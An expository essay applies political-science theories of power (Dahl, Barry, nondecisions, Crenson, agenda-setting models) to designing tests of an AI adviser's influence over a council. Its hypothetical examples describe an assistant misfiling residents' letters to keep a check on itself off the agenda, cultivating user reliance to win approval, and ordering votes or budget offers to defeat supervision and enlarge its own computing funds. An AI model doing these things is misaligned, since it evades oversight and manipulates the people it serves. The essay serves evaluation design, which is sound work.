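Dahl couldn't assign positions to senators at random, but a tester with a simulated council can toss a coin to decide whether the assistant recommends each proposal in a set. Routine and contested proposals will then be about equally common in both groups, and any remaining difference in pass rates comes from the recommendation or from chance. In small tests, chance is a serious problem. With 20 votes in each group, a gap of 0.15 is no larger than its own standard error, and a tester would need about 160 votes in each group to have a good chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standards. Few real councils vote that often, so the members would have to be paid volunteers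 or other language models, and it's uncertain how well either would stand in for councillors.

The coin also removes the assistant's choice of what to recommend, so the result shows how much influence the assistant can have but not in which direction it tends to use it. To learn the direction, the tester needs further runs in which the assistant chooses its own advice.

### Power, luck and anticipated reactions

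Even an adviser with a firm position of its own may get what it wants without doing anything. The political theorist Brian Barry called this luck. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) quotes his definitions: luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying adds to that probability. If the assistant wants a certain kind of proposal to pass, and the figures come from a properly controlled test, its luck is 0.55 and its decisiveness is 0.15, which add up to a success rate of 0.70. Someone who reported only that the council follows the assistant's wishes 70 percent of the time would mostly be reporting luck.

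Decisiveness here equals M, but Barry used "power" more broadly to mean how much opposition an actor can overcome. Two assistants might each raise the pass rate of proposals from 55 to 70 percent on an evenly divided council. On a hostile council, where such proposals pass only 10 percent of the time, the first might raise the rate to 12 percent and the second to 45 percent. The second has much more power in Barry's sense, but a test on the divided council alone would not distinguish them. Lukes and Haglund illustrate the same idea with countries. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier but no more powerful as a result.

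Keith Dowding extended Barry's idea to groups that regularly get what they want because of how society is organized, which he called systematic luck. His main example was capitalists, who benefit because elections and short time horizons keep governments from moving to socialism. To tell luck from power, he proposed challenging a group's interests to see whether it can respond, since a group that has only luck can't.

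Lukes and Haglund think this understates capitalists' power. A single match between someone's interests and an outcome may be luck, like winning a lottery, but a match that continues for decades needs an explanation. They argue that business constrains politicians merely by carrying on as usual, because a government's chances of reelection depend heavily on how business behaves. Dowding himself acknowledged that politicians may hold back because they fear businesspeople would intervene.

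Political scientists call this an anticipated reaction, and it's hard to capture with M. Suppose a council member wants a clerk to check every one of the assistant's replies. She expects it to bring up the late budget papers again, so she proposes checking one reply in twenty. The assistant says nothing and the motion passes. Nothing it did at that meeting came before her decision to weaken the motion, so a comparison of its speech with its silence would give an M of zero. In Barry's terms it looks lucky. Yet she would have proposed the full check if the council had used a different adviser. (Had she dropped the motion altogether, this would be a case for the second face.)

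A tester can catch some of this by varying whether the assistant takes part, instead of what it recommends. In half of the runs, the tester could tell members beforehand that the assistant will not comment on the item, then compare how strict their motions are. The tester could also use Dowding's challenge and see whether the assistant fights the full check when the council does propose it, and whether it wins. A member may also fear an assistant that would never have objected. That fear would still be evidence that the assistant has influence, but not that it sought it.

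### Advice that gains weight with use

So far M has been a fixed number, but a council that has taken good advice for a year probably checks it less carefully than it did in the first week. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this mathematically. The model concerns boxing, an old proposal to make an AI system safe by letting it only answer questions. People are always free to ignore the answers. Oberman gives the example of a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking. A year later, the driver follows the route turn by turn and couldn't reconstruct it alone.

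The model divides a person's behavior into two parts. In each round, with probability ε, the person does what the advice directs. With probability 1 − ε, they do what they would have done anyway. Reliance, ε, then changes according to the rule

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. A flattering or habit-forming message has a high η, and a plain answer may have an η of zero. The factor (1 − ε) slows the growth of reliance as less independent behavior remains.

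For example, a person might start with no reliance on an adviser that builds it at a rate of 0.1 per round. Without decay, each round leaves 90 percent of the person's remaining independence, so reliance after ten rounds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. With a decay rate of 0.05 per round, reliance (ε) has a ceiling of 2/3, where gains equal losses: 0.1 × (1 − ε) = 0.05 × ε.

| Rounds | Reliance without decay | Reliance with decay of 0.05 |
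|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Limit | 1 | 2/3 |

Oberman connects ε with Dahl's definition by treating what the person would do unaided as Dahl's "otherwise". ε equals Dahl's M only if the person would never have taken the recommended action unaided. If they would have taken it with probability p, the advice can change only the remaining cases, and M = ε × (1 − p). If the council is treated as a single person with p = 0.55, an M of 0.15 corresponds to a reliance (ε) of 1/3. If reliance rose to 0.65, M would be about 0.29.

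Oberman measures the person's power by what they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. In the simplest example, the person chooses between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy alternative worth 0, and always chooses the hard task when alone. If the adviser recommends the easy one, they can expect only 1 − ε per round. An adviser that always recommends the hard task does no harm, and M is zero because the person would have chosen that task anyway. But the guarantee is still only 1 − ε, since the person couldn't fully resist if the advice changed. A tester who observes only good advice could therefore record an M near zero for an adviser even if people would follow almost any advice it gave.

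Oberman proves more generally that relying more on the adviser never increases what the person can guarantee, if the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done. Language models easily meet this condition, since they can write almost anything.

### When building reliance pays

An adviser may have no interest in building reliance. Oberman supposes that it receives approval in each round and tries to maximize the total, discounting later rounds by a factor γ, as in the POWER formula. Users who already rely on the adviser second-guess it less, so each unit of reliance adds α to their approval. In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that builds reliance. The second choice, which Oberman calls cultivating, lowers immediate approval by c.

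Cultivating once, from zero reliance and without decay, adds αη to approval in every later round. The discounted total is αηγ/(1 − γ). This exceeds the cost when γ is greater than c/(αη + c). With decay, the threshold is

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

If α is 1 and both c and η are 0.1, the threshold without decay is 0.5. A decay of 0.05 raises it only to about 0.51. Without decay, an adviser that values the future more (a higher γ) gets closer to complete control. With γ = 0.45, it always gives the helpful answer. With γ = 0.55, it cultivates for two rounds, raising reliance to 0.19, and then stops because further cultivation would lose more than it gains. With γ = 0.9, it stops when reliance reaches 8/9, which takes 21 rounds.

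The length of the relationship matters for the same reason. Oberman considers sessions after which reliance resets to zero, with α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95. Cultivating in the opening round loses 0.1 immediately and adds 0.01 to approval in every remaining round. The discounted gain is about 0.097 in a 15-round session and about 0.102 in a 16-round session, so it outweighs the loss only in the longer one.

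The switch has a tiny immediate effect. In the 16-round session, cultivating reliance benefits the adviser only in the opening round, so reliance reaches just 1 percent. With the same numbers and no resets, the adviser would cultivate reliance for 64 rounds and bring it to about 47 percent. The example shows that an adviser with the same goal can behave differently in a short test and a long deployment, not that the sixteenth message is dangerous. Oberman therefore argues that evaluators should give a system's memory and the length of its relationships as much attention as its disposition.

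### What a cap and a reset can limit

Suppose a tester confirms before deployment that users hardly rely on the adviser, then requires that no message shift behavior by more than the current level of reliance. This safeguard would do nothing in this model, because reliance is defined as the most that a message can shift behavior. Every message would pass, and reliance could still rise.

A cap is a limit on reliance that the conversation can't change. For example, the council might decide half of its items before anyone sees the assistant's advice. Oberman proves that with a cap of ε̄, the value the person can still guarantee falls by at most ε̄/(1 − γ)², whatever situation they start from. The bound can be loose. If γ is 0.9 and each round is worth at most 1, the total is at most 10, and a cap of 0.05 guarantees only that the loss is no more than 5.

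A cap doesn't undo earlier decisions, either. Oberman demonstrates this with a bad state that nobody can leave. Suppose the cap is 0.05 and the assistant recommends at every meeting that the council sell its only hall, a sale the members would never make unprompted and could never reverse. At the cap, the chance that they still own the hall after 50 meetings is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. A low M at each meeting can add up to near-certain success when the assistant can keep asking and the council has to give in only once.

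A reset returns reliance to a fixed level after a set number of rounds. If the sessions are short enough, as in the 15-round example, the adviser never gains by building reliance. A cap that leaves room for reliance to grow doesn't remove the incentive to build it. But a reset doesn't limit influence during a session. If a user starts at 0.5 and the adviser builds reliance at 0.1 per round, reliance can reach about 0.81 by the last round of a ten-round session. Neither a reset nor a cap can recover the hall.

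It's also unclear what would count as a reset in practice. Oberman describes it as a memory wipe, but ε describes a person's habits. Clearing the assistant's memory of the council would not get the members to start reading the budget papers again. Rotating members or meeting for a while without the assistant might be closer to what the model requires.

### What the model leaves out

Oberman calls the rule for reliance a deliberate caricature. In the model, reliance depends on how the adviser cultivates it, not on the quality of the advice. Real users presumably lose trust when they notice that advice was bad. The model also represents all of a person's reliance with a single number, although a council member might follow the assistant on grammar and ignore it on taxes.

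The person in the model either obeys or carries on as before, but real people also learn from advice without following it. In Oberman's own example, a driver infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. This may be the most common response in a council, since members who read a good briefing can reach their own conclusion. The advice then influences their decision but doesn't determine it.

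The model also holds the person's unaided ability constant, though people can lose skills they don't use. It leaves out changes in what the person wants, which belong to the third face. It covers only one person and one adviser, whereas members of a council can warn each other or all come to depend on the same assistant.

Oberman didn't fit the model to data, so 0.1 and 0.05 are illustrations, not estimates of how quickly people come to rely on AI systems. The results show that an adviser that plans perfectly to maximize approval would have a reason to build reliance under certain conditions, but not that any existing AI system does so. The model is still a useful guide to designing tests because its quantities can be measured in principle.

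### What a test of an AI adviser would record

A first-face test should include proposals on which the assistant will recommend something members don't already favor, because otherwise its advice can't change much. The tester should ask members for their positions before they see any advice. The assistant should have a stake in some of the proposals, such as the clerk's check or a plan to replace the assistant, and no stake in others, such as road repairs.

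For each proposal, the record would contain:

- the issue, and whether the outcome affects the assistant
- each member's position before and after the advice
- what the assistant recommended, when, and with what arguments or threats
- each member's vote, and the result
- the results of matching runs in which the assistant was silent, argued the other way or was absent
- how often members checked the advice or asked for reasons
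- how much influence the members thought the assistant had

Individual votes matter because the result alone can hide influence. A proposal that would have passed by six votes to one might pass by four to three after the assistant opposes it. M for the result is zero, but two members have switched sides, and their votes would have changed the outcome on a closer issue. Repeating the test with friendly, divided and hostile councils would show how much opposition the assistant can overcome, which is power in Barry's sense.

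A single short session can measure only the starting level of reliance, so the test has to run for many meetings. The assistant could give sound advice at most of them and, at planned intervals, recommend something that members had said they opposed. The share of members who go along with it at the first, tenth and twentieth meetings would show whether reliance is growing. If the group then met several times without the assistant, another such recommendation on its return would show how fast reliance fades.

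The tester would then report M separately for each issue and period. Suppose M on motions about supervising the assistant rises from 0.15 to 0.30 over twenty meetings, while M on road repairs stays at 0.15. If the unaided pass rate is still 0.55, reliance on the assistant in supervision motions has doubled from one third to two thirds. General trust in the assistant would not easily explain a rise on only one issue, so the tester should next examine what the assistant told members about supervision between the votes.

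## The second face: the dispute over issues that never come up

A tester can calculate M only from proposals the council voted on. The clerk's check never came to a vote, because the assistant misfiled the residents' letters. The assistant could therefore have an M of zero on everything the council decided and still have settled the one matter that affected its own freedom.

Bachrach and Baratz thought Dahl's study of New Haven had a gap of this kind. They argued this in articles in 1962 and 1963 and in a book about Baltimore, *Power and Poverty* (1970). Their critics replied that nobody can study an issue that never came up, and the two sides were still arguing in 1975.

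### The argument step by step

Bachrach and Baratz started from a remark by the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1960 that "organization is the mobilization of bias". He meant that any way of organizing politics lets some conflicts in and keeps others out. Bachrach and Baratz later defined the mobilization of bias, in a passage Lukes quotes, as a set of dominant values, beliefs, rituals and procedures that consistently benefits some people at the expense of others. For example, a council might accept agenda items only from its own members. This rule applies to everyone, but it favors residents who know a member.

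The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every political body has rules and customs that let in some complaints more easily than others.
2. The people who benefit are well placed to defend these rules and customs. Often they need only support the usual procedure.
3. Keeping a demand from reaching a vote protects their interests as well as defeating it would, so this too is an exercise of power.
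4. A demand that never reaches a vote leaves no decision for a researcher to trace.
5. A researcher who traces only decisions will therefore miss this kind of power, and may find that power is widely spread when it isn't.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a town's residents have 20 demands. Eight would cost the largest employer money, and none of those eight reaches the council. On the other twelve, the employer, the shopkeepers and the tenants each get their way four times. A researcher who counts votes would find the three groups equally successful. But the employer got what it wanted on 12 of the 20 demands, or 60 percent. The town fits a remark by the political scientist Matthew Crenson, quoted by Lukes, that a system with pluralistic decisions "can be unified in its non-decision-making".

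However, the 60 percent is a success rate, and the employer may have been lucky. Perhaps nobody pressed the eight demands very hard. Most of the dispute was about how a researcher could tell whether this was so.

Bachrach and Baratz were criticizing a method, not claiming that an elite runs every town. They wrote that elitism was "neither foreordained nor omnipresent", and that the mobilization of bias can benefit a clear majority, as opponents of the Vietnam War had found. Lukes makes their criticism more specific. He notes that Dahl concluded that almost any dissatisfied group in New Haven could find a spokesman among the politicians, but had looked only at groups that succeeded.

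### What counts as a nondecision

In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) say a nondecision-making situation exists when dominant values, accepted rules, existing power relations and instruments of force, alone or together, keep grievances from growing into issues that call for a decision. They distinguish this from deciding not to act. If the council debates the clerk's check and postpones it, the members have made a decision, and Dahl's method can deal with it.

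By 1970 they were describing a nondecision as itself a decision, one that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. *Power and Poverty* and the debate around it supply many forms:

- Force: opponents attack or jail the people who raise the demand.
- Threats: an employer hints that people who complain may lose their jobs.
- Co-optation: leaders give critics a post or some other benefit, and the critics drop the demand.
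- Appeals to accepted values: opponents call the demand unpatriotic or contrary to the town's traditions, so that nobody has to discuss its merits.
- Procedure: officials rule the demand out of order or send it to a committee for lengthy study.
- New rules: leaders change the procedure so that such demands no longer qualify.
- Silence: people expect to lose, or to suffer for speaking, and never voice the demand.
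- Obstruction: officials wreck the measure while carrying it out. This comes after a decision, so it's hard to call it agenda control.

In the 2025 preface that Circus Bazaar published, Lukes discusses the political strategist Steve Bannon's advice to "flood the zone", which means producing so much news that opponents can't concentrate on any of it. An issue can then get no real attention even though nobody has kept it off the agenda, as when a council receives 300 agenda items the night before a meeting.

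Silence is the hardest form to study. Bachrach and Baratz's main example comes from *Small Town in Mass Society* (1958), Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a place they called Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances, but they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that few of its leaders were professionals, and that it traditionally decided everything by unanimous vote. According to Bachrach and Baratz, the only decision anyone made about the grievances was the administrators' own decision to say nothing. But the administrators expected that the town's leaders could, and would, act against them.

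### Crenson's steel towns

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Crenson tried to explain why so many American cities had taken so long to treat dirty air as a political problem. The book is the best-known attempt to explain a nonissue with evidence, and he designed it to answer the charge that this could not be done.

He began with Gary and East Chicago, two neighboring steel towns in Indiana with similar populations and similarly bad air. East Chicago adopted a pollution ordinance in 1949, but Gary didn't until 1962. If dirty air were enough to make people demand a law, the two should have acted at about the same time.

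Crenson emphasized the difference in the structure of local industry. U.S. Steel had founded Gary and dominated its economy, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Gary also had a strong party organization, which East Chicago lacked when it passed its ordinance. In Crenson's account, people in Gary expected U.S. Steel to oppose pollution control, and for years this expectation was enough to stall the issue with hardly any action by the company. One activist recalled that its executives would agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way, whereas an open fight might at least have led somewhere. The issue finally arose partly because state or federal authorities might otherwise have stepped in, and even then the company's presumed wishes influenced the ordinance's contents.

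Crenson then studied 51 cities, using the National Opinion Research Center's survey interviews with local leaders. Pollution was less likely to be an issue where industry had a reputation for power. Strong party organizations also tended to keep it from becoming an issue. Crenson argued that this was because clean air goes to everyone, so a party can't hand it out as a favor to its supporters.

The comparison of the two towns shows, as a study of Gary alone could not, that a steel town with Gary's air could pass an ordinance in 1949, so Gary's delay of 13 years needs explaining. It is much weaker evidence about the cause. People in a town with one dominant employer have more reason to worry about their jobs, and many in Gary may have decided to put up with the smoke to protect them. The same worry would also produce the pattern in the 51 cities, since industry probably seems powerful in the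 places that depend heavily on it. Power was also measured by reputation, a method Dahl and his allies had attacked in Hunter's work. Leaders might call industry powerful because nobody ever challenges it.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, admired Crenson's ingenuity but objected that the 51 cities had become "little more than statistical artifacts". A correlation across cities doesn't show who kept what off the agenda in any of them. The Gary chapters name a company and describe how its influence worked, but they cover only one city. The two halves of the study support each other, but neither fully makes up for the other's gaps.

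### Too many things that didn't happen

Polsby had made the most famous objection in 1963. For every event there are infinitely many alternatives that did not happen, so anyone who studies non-events has to say which ones matter. He was satisfied with choosing outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted and didn't get. He rejected letting outsiders choose outcomes that the residents didn't think important. He also thought Dahl's method had a reasonable chance of detecting goals that people explicitly pursued in some way.

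Bachrach and Baratz nearly accepted these terms. In their 1963 article they conceded that a nondecision is invisible, but argued that researchers can observe both the latent issue and the biased rules that act on it. In 1970 they told researchers to look for grievances, which narrows the infinite list to complaints that somebody actually has. Some grievances are overt and have already produced an issue. Others are covert and remain outside the political system, but an investigator can still find them. If there are no grievances of either kind, the researcher has to presume that people agree with the way things are.

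The remaining disagreement is about people who want something and don't pursue it. Springdale's school administrators could presumably have told an interviewer what was wrong, but they hadn't raised anything with the town. A researcher who starts with a list of decisions and interviews the participants has no particular reason to talk to them. The twenty residents did pursue their demand, so a follower of Polsby could find them too, by reading the council's mail as well as its minutes.

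Debnam thought the idea was unnecessary because researchers could do any useful work it required by analyzing decisions. In reply, Bachrach and Baratz (1975), in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, accused him of contradicting himself by holding both that researchers could observe acts of suppression with the usual methods and that these acts were non-events and so unobservable. They have a point, but Debnam's position does little damage to theirs, because if a decision analyst is willing to trace rejected letters and abandoned proposals, it hardly matters what the analyst calls the work.

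Lukes answers Polsby differently. He argues that even if researchers can't show that someone exercised power in a given case, someone may still have done so. He is right, and this is a good reason not to treat a lack of evidence as proof that nothing is wrong, but it doesn't help a researcher who has to report a finding.

### Who decides what should have come up

Most grievances never become issues anywhere. One resident of our town may be angry about the color of the library doors, but the council could have failed to debate it without anyone using power to keep it off the agenda. So before attributing a demand's absence to power, a researcher needs some reason to expect that it would otherwise have come up.

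Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, doubted that researchers had any such reason apart from their own politics. According to Lukes, the core of his argument is that when people don't behave as a researcher's theory predicts they would if left to themselves, either someone exercised power over them or the theory is wrong. Wolfinger saw no way to tell which. He also thought that there were endless possible nondecisions, so people of any ideology could find the ones they were looking for.

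*Power and Poverty* itself provides a good example of how broad the term "nondecision" can be. In Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. They even included the main business association's support for racial integration, because they thought it sustained the split between middle-class and militant Black residents and so weakened the militants. If hindering a group and helping it both count, it's hard to imagine what wouldn't. Wolfinger added that under the 1970 definition, a decision-maker seems to commit a nondecision every time he wins.

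Merelman's *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* (1968) had already raised a similar worry. Merelman called Bachrach, Baratz and their allies "neo-elitists" and invoked the philosopher Karl Popper's test that a scientific theory must be falsifiable. On their view, business leaders have power if they win a vote, and the absence of a vote seems to show their power as well.

The rule about grievances is a partial defense, because a researcher who looks for grievances and finds none has to report that there was no nondecision. The rule doesn't help with the Baltimore examples, where almost any response to a grievance would count as suppressing it. Frey (1971), in *Comment*, also noticed that one of the book's definitions requires the suppression to succeed, while another requires only an attempt.

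Frey proposed that researchers first establish what attempts at influence to expect, and only then look for what prevented them. For the first step he drew on the political scientist Andrew McFarland, who had suggested either stating one's assumptions about human behavior openly or comparing cases. Crenson compared cases, which is the best answer to Wolfinger that the debate produced. He didn't have to assume that people in a steel town would want an ordinance, because East Chicago had passed one.

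The choice of comparison can still affect the conclusion. If Crenson had compared Gary with a steel town that waited until 1965 to act, Gary would have looked prompt. Using 51 cities reduces this risk, and a researcher can reduce it further by choosing the comparison before learning the result.

### Silence out of agreement, apathy or fear

People with a grievance may keep quiet even though nobody has silenced them. Wolfinger cites the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that it can be rational for individuals to stay out of collective action when their own effort is unlikely to change the result. Clean air is a standard example. Each resident of Gary would have gained a little from an ordinance but borne all the trouble of their own campaigning. Comparing matched cases also helps test this explanation. Residents of East Chicago faced the same difficulty and got their ordinance anyway, so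 it can't explain the delay in Gary unless campaigning was harder there.

Bachrach and Baratz understood the problem, because their definition of power depended on people's reasons. In 1963 they imagined an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt, and the man obeys. The sentry exercised power if the man halted out of fear, but not if he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries and would have halted without the gun. An observer would see the same thing in both cases.

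Bachrach and Baratz answered the objection that this requires mind-reading by saying that courts infer intent from behavior all the time. But in *Power and Poverty* they warned that direct questions would be of little use, because those involved might be unaware of what had happened, want to hide it or be preoccupied with their defeat. Wolfinger pointed out that this made the evidence very hard to get, and that Bachrach and Baratz had surveyed Baltimore residents but hardly mentioned the results.

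Political scientists argued for years about why a New Haven commission that included prominent businessmen never objected to the urban renewal proposals of the mayor, Richard Lee, which it reviewed. Dahl took the lack of objections as one sign among many that business did not run the program. Bachrach and Baratz suggested that the commission, or the interests it represented, might have been so powerful that Lee proposed only what it would accept. Wolfinger, who had observed Lee and his aides at work, responded by comparing cities on a measure based on federal grants. New Haven's program in 1966 came to about $790 per resident, against an average of about $54. It's hard to believe that fear of business had kept the program small. But the figure doesn't show which projects Lee left out, and businessmen may have liked a large program.

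Fear of other people's reactions can also silence the supposed elite. Wolfinger describes Delbert Miller's study of Seattle, which used the reputational method and identified a power structure of big businessmen. Most of them favored a right-to-work law, which restricts agreements that make workers join or pay a union. They were afraid to support it publicly, and it lost. Fear can also lead officials to take up an issue. In Springdale, the town of the silent school administrators, a community club sometimes gathered enough support for a measure that the village board adopted it to head off a rival slate of candidates.

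Merelman thought the best guide to what people expect from the powerful is what the powerful have visibly done. If the Springdale administrators feared the town's leaders, those leaders had probably defeated someone before, and a researcher could find out whom. Bachrach and Baratz had themselves written that threats lose credibility if nobody ever carries them out, which supports his view. But a reputation may outlast the events that produced it. In Gary, people seem to have deferred to a company because of its size and history, with no recent fight over pollution to remember.

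Bachrach and Baratz said that where no one has a grievance, one cannot determine empirically whether the consensus is genuine, and they suggested leaving the question to a philosopher. By 1975 they suspected that their idea of interests had been too narrow, and they credited Crenson and Lukes with pointing this out. Lukes answered that power can shape what people want, which is the third face.

### Who kept the issue off

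Debnam's main criticism was that "nondecision" covers two different things. One is covert control, where somebody deliberately keeps a matter from coming up, as when an official hides a petition. The other is the mobilization of bias, where rules and customs have the same effect without anyone intending it. A tradition of unanimous votes is an example, and it may sometimes frustrate the people in charge. Debnam accepted that deliberate inaction was a proper subject for the study of power.

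Bachrach and Baratz were less interested in intention. They counted keeping up barriers as power whether people did it "consciously or unconsciously". Lukes thought this was still too focused on individuals. He called their Baltimore study thin because it mostly covered choices by the mayor and business leaders, such as appointments and task forces, and neglected leaders' inaction and the effect of institutions that had long kept Black residents out of the city's politics.

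Lukes is probably right about Baltimore, but his approach makes it harder to name anyone responsible, because any rule benefits many groups, and some of them may do nothing to maintain it. U.S. Steel is a borderline case. It gained from Gary's silence about pollution and people deferred to it, but Crenson attributes that silence mostly to the company's reputation, not to anything it did about pollution. Whether the company was an actor or only a beneficiary depends on whether it knew about its reputation and relied on it.

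More than one sufficient cause can also keep an item off the agenda, a possibility that Lukes discusses for power in general. Suppose the assistant misfiles the letters, but the council also requires a member to sponsor any resident's item, and this item has no sponsor. Either obstacle alone would keep the clerk's check off the agenda. If a researcher removes the assistant and leaves the rule, nothing changes, and the assistant seems to have had no effect. Removing only the rule also leaves the item off the agenda. The researcher would have to remove both to see that the item could get through, and then restore each separately to see that it blocks the item on its own.

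Finally, Debnam objected that nondecisions happen at the boundary between political and nonpolitical matters, and that no one can say precisely where this boundary is. He is right about whole towns. No one can say exactly when smoke in Gary became a political matter, for example. But the boundary is much clearer for a body with a written agenda, which will make it easier to test an AI system that drafts such an agenda.

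### What a finding of agenda control requires

The two camps were closer than their tone suggests. In *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"* (1971), Wolfinger agreed with Frey that researchers who study only open conflict miss many exercises of power, and said he knew of no one who disputed it. He pointed out that Dahl had also counted proposals that passed without opposition. That still leaves out proposals that nobody got to make. For those, the arguments on both sides imply that a researcher should be able to show the following:

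- Somebody wanted the matter raised, and there is evidence of this besides the researcher's own opinion, such as a letter, a complaint or an interview.
- The body in question could have acted on it. A town council that never debates interest rates hasn't suppressed anything.
- A matched case, or an assumption stated in advance, gives reason to expect that the demand would have come up. East Chicago served this purpose for Gary.
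- The demand stopped at a particular point, and the researcher can say whether an act, a rule or people's expectations stopped it.
- The people who kept quiet had some reason other than agreement, indifference or the ordinary trouble of organizing. Crenson could not entirely rule out that residents of Gary put jobs first.
- The demand would have got further without the suspected cause. If removing that cause changes nothing, the researcher has checked for a second one.
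- The party that kept the matter off the agenda is distinct from those who merely benefited. If a rule did all the work, the finding is that the rule is biased, and the researcher then asks who maintains it.
- Some possible result would have counted against the finding, and the researcher said beforehand what it was.

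## Tests for agenda control by AI systems

A tester who invents a council can meet most of these requirements more easily than Crenson could in Indiana. The tester writes the residents' letters, so there is evidence that somebody wanted the matter raised. The tester can also run the same meeting twice with one detail changed. How much an AI system could gain by drafting the agenda depends on how the council votes, and political scientists and economists have worked out the gain for several cases.

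### When the order of votes decides

Suppose three council members are choosing whether to check all of the assistant's replies, one in twenty, or none.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Full | Sample | None |
| Brook | Sample | None | Full |
| Cole | None | Full | Sample |

Brook thinks a full check would cost too much. Cole thinks that a sample would waste a clerk's time and that the council should do a full check or none. Ames and Cole prefer the full check to the sample, Ames and Brook prefer the sample to no check, and Brook and Cole prefer no check to the full check. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, which is called a voting cycle.

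The council votes on two of the options and then puts the winner against the third. If the members simply vote for what they like better each time, the option that enters last always wins:

- Full against sample, then none: the full check wins and then loses to none.
- Sample against none, then full: the sample wins and then loses to the full check.
- None against full, then sample: none wins and then loses to the sample.

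An assistant that wanted the "no check" option to win would only have to put it last in the voting order. Everyone would vote honestly, and the minutes would show a clear majority for the result.

Members who look ahead can upset this plan. When the full check comes last, Brook, who likes it least, sees that the sample would lose to it in the second vote. He therefore votes for no check in the first round, and no check goes on to win. But each of the three options wins under some order, so an assistant that knows how the members vote can still pick the result.

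Without a cycle, order matters much less. If Cole's second choice were the sample instead of the full check, the sample would beat both other options and win in any order. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concludes that the agenda alone can apparently determine a group's decision within a range of circumstances, though the limits of that range were then unknown. The research grew out of a real meeting where a large flying club was to vote on which aircraft to own.

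### An agenda setter who reacts to each vote

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, studied how well foresight protects voters when one person makes all the proposals. Their example has four policies, W, X, Y and Z, which the agenda setter likes in that order. The three voters rank them differently:

- Voter 1: Z, W, X, Y
- Voter 2: X, Y, Z, W
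- Voter 3: Y, Z, W, X

The current policy is Z, the setter's least favorite. A majority prefers Y to Z, X to Y, and W to X. The political scientist Richard McKelvey pointed out in 1976 that if voters don't look ahead, the setter can propose Y, then X, then W, and win each time. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that voters who do look ahead can limit a setter who must announce all the proposals beforehand. In this example, the setter can then get no better than X.

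Ali and colleagues instead let the setter choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. The result follows from working backward:

1. With one vote left and Z in force, the setter proposes Y, the only policy that beats Z.
2. With two votes left, the setter again proposes Y. If it passes, the setter can move from Y to X in the last vote. If it fails, the result will be Y. A majority prefers X to Y, so the proposal passes.
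3. With three votes left, accepting Y leads eventually to W, and rejecting it leads to X. A majority prefers W to X, so Y passes again.

The council ends up with W, even though all three voters prefer the policy they started with. They correctly foresee where the votes will lead, but at each vote a majority still finds that rejecting the proposal would lead to something worse.

The setter can always get its favorite policy, whatever the starting policy, if there are enough rounds and the problem is "manipulable", meaning that for every other policy there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. If the list of policies is finite and no one's ranking has ties, one fewer round than the number of policies is enough.

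An earlier version of the paper, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), includes a case in which the condition fails. In that case, no policy is better than X for both the setter and a majority. If the starting policy is Z, the setter gets X however many rounds there are, because voters know that the setter will eventually settle for X and they reject anything they like less than X.

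Decisions with three or more dimensions almost always meet the condition in the standard models. Decisions also meet it if the setter can attach payments to them, and in that case three rounds are enough under majority rule. A setter facing a simpler decision may therefore gain by bundling it with other matters, even ones already settled. The setter also needs a deadline, such as the end of the budget year. Ali and colleagues cite work showing that endless chances to reconsider severely limit the setter's power.

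The model assumes that nobody else can make a proposal and that everyone can predict how the others will vote. A council whose members can add items from the floor doesn't meet the first assumption. Still, a test in which the assistant drafts only one agenda could miss much of the assistant's power. The tester should let the assistant redraft the agenda after each vote, and should record any deadlines it sets or unrelated matters it ties together.

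### Take it or leave it

An agenda setter can gain a lot from a single vote if the alternative to its proposal is bad enough for voters. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a committee or official who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed by law or by last year's budget.

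Suppose the council spends $20,000 a year on the assistant's computing, and the assistant drafts the new figure. If the council rejects that figure, spending stays at $20,000. The median member, with as many colleagues wanting more as wanting less, would like $50,000. If this member dislikes spending $30,000 too much and $30,000 too little equally, $80,000 is as bad as $20,000. A proposal of $79,000 is slightly better than keeping the current budget, so it passes with the votes of the median member and everyone who wants more, even though it is $29,000 above what the median member wanted.

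If the fallback q is below the median m, the limit is 2m − q. A fallback of zero would raise it to $100,000, and a fallback of $40,000 would lower it to $60,000. If the council already spends $50,000 or more, no increase can pass. The setter can extract more when the fallback is worse. Romer and Rosenthal therefore reach the odd conclusion that most voters may be better off if the setter can raise some tax without asking them, because a setter who already has a modest budget can't threaten voters with no service at all.

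They suggested testing the model on Oregon's school districts, where voters had to approve larger budgets. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal later did so in *The twilight of the setter?*, using a change in the law. Before 1987, the fallback was often zero or very low. From 1987 through 1990, a "safety net" kept it at or above the previous year's spending in dollars. As the model predicts, this sharply limited how far setters could use the threat of the fallback to get relatively large budgets approved.

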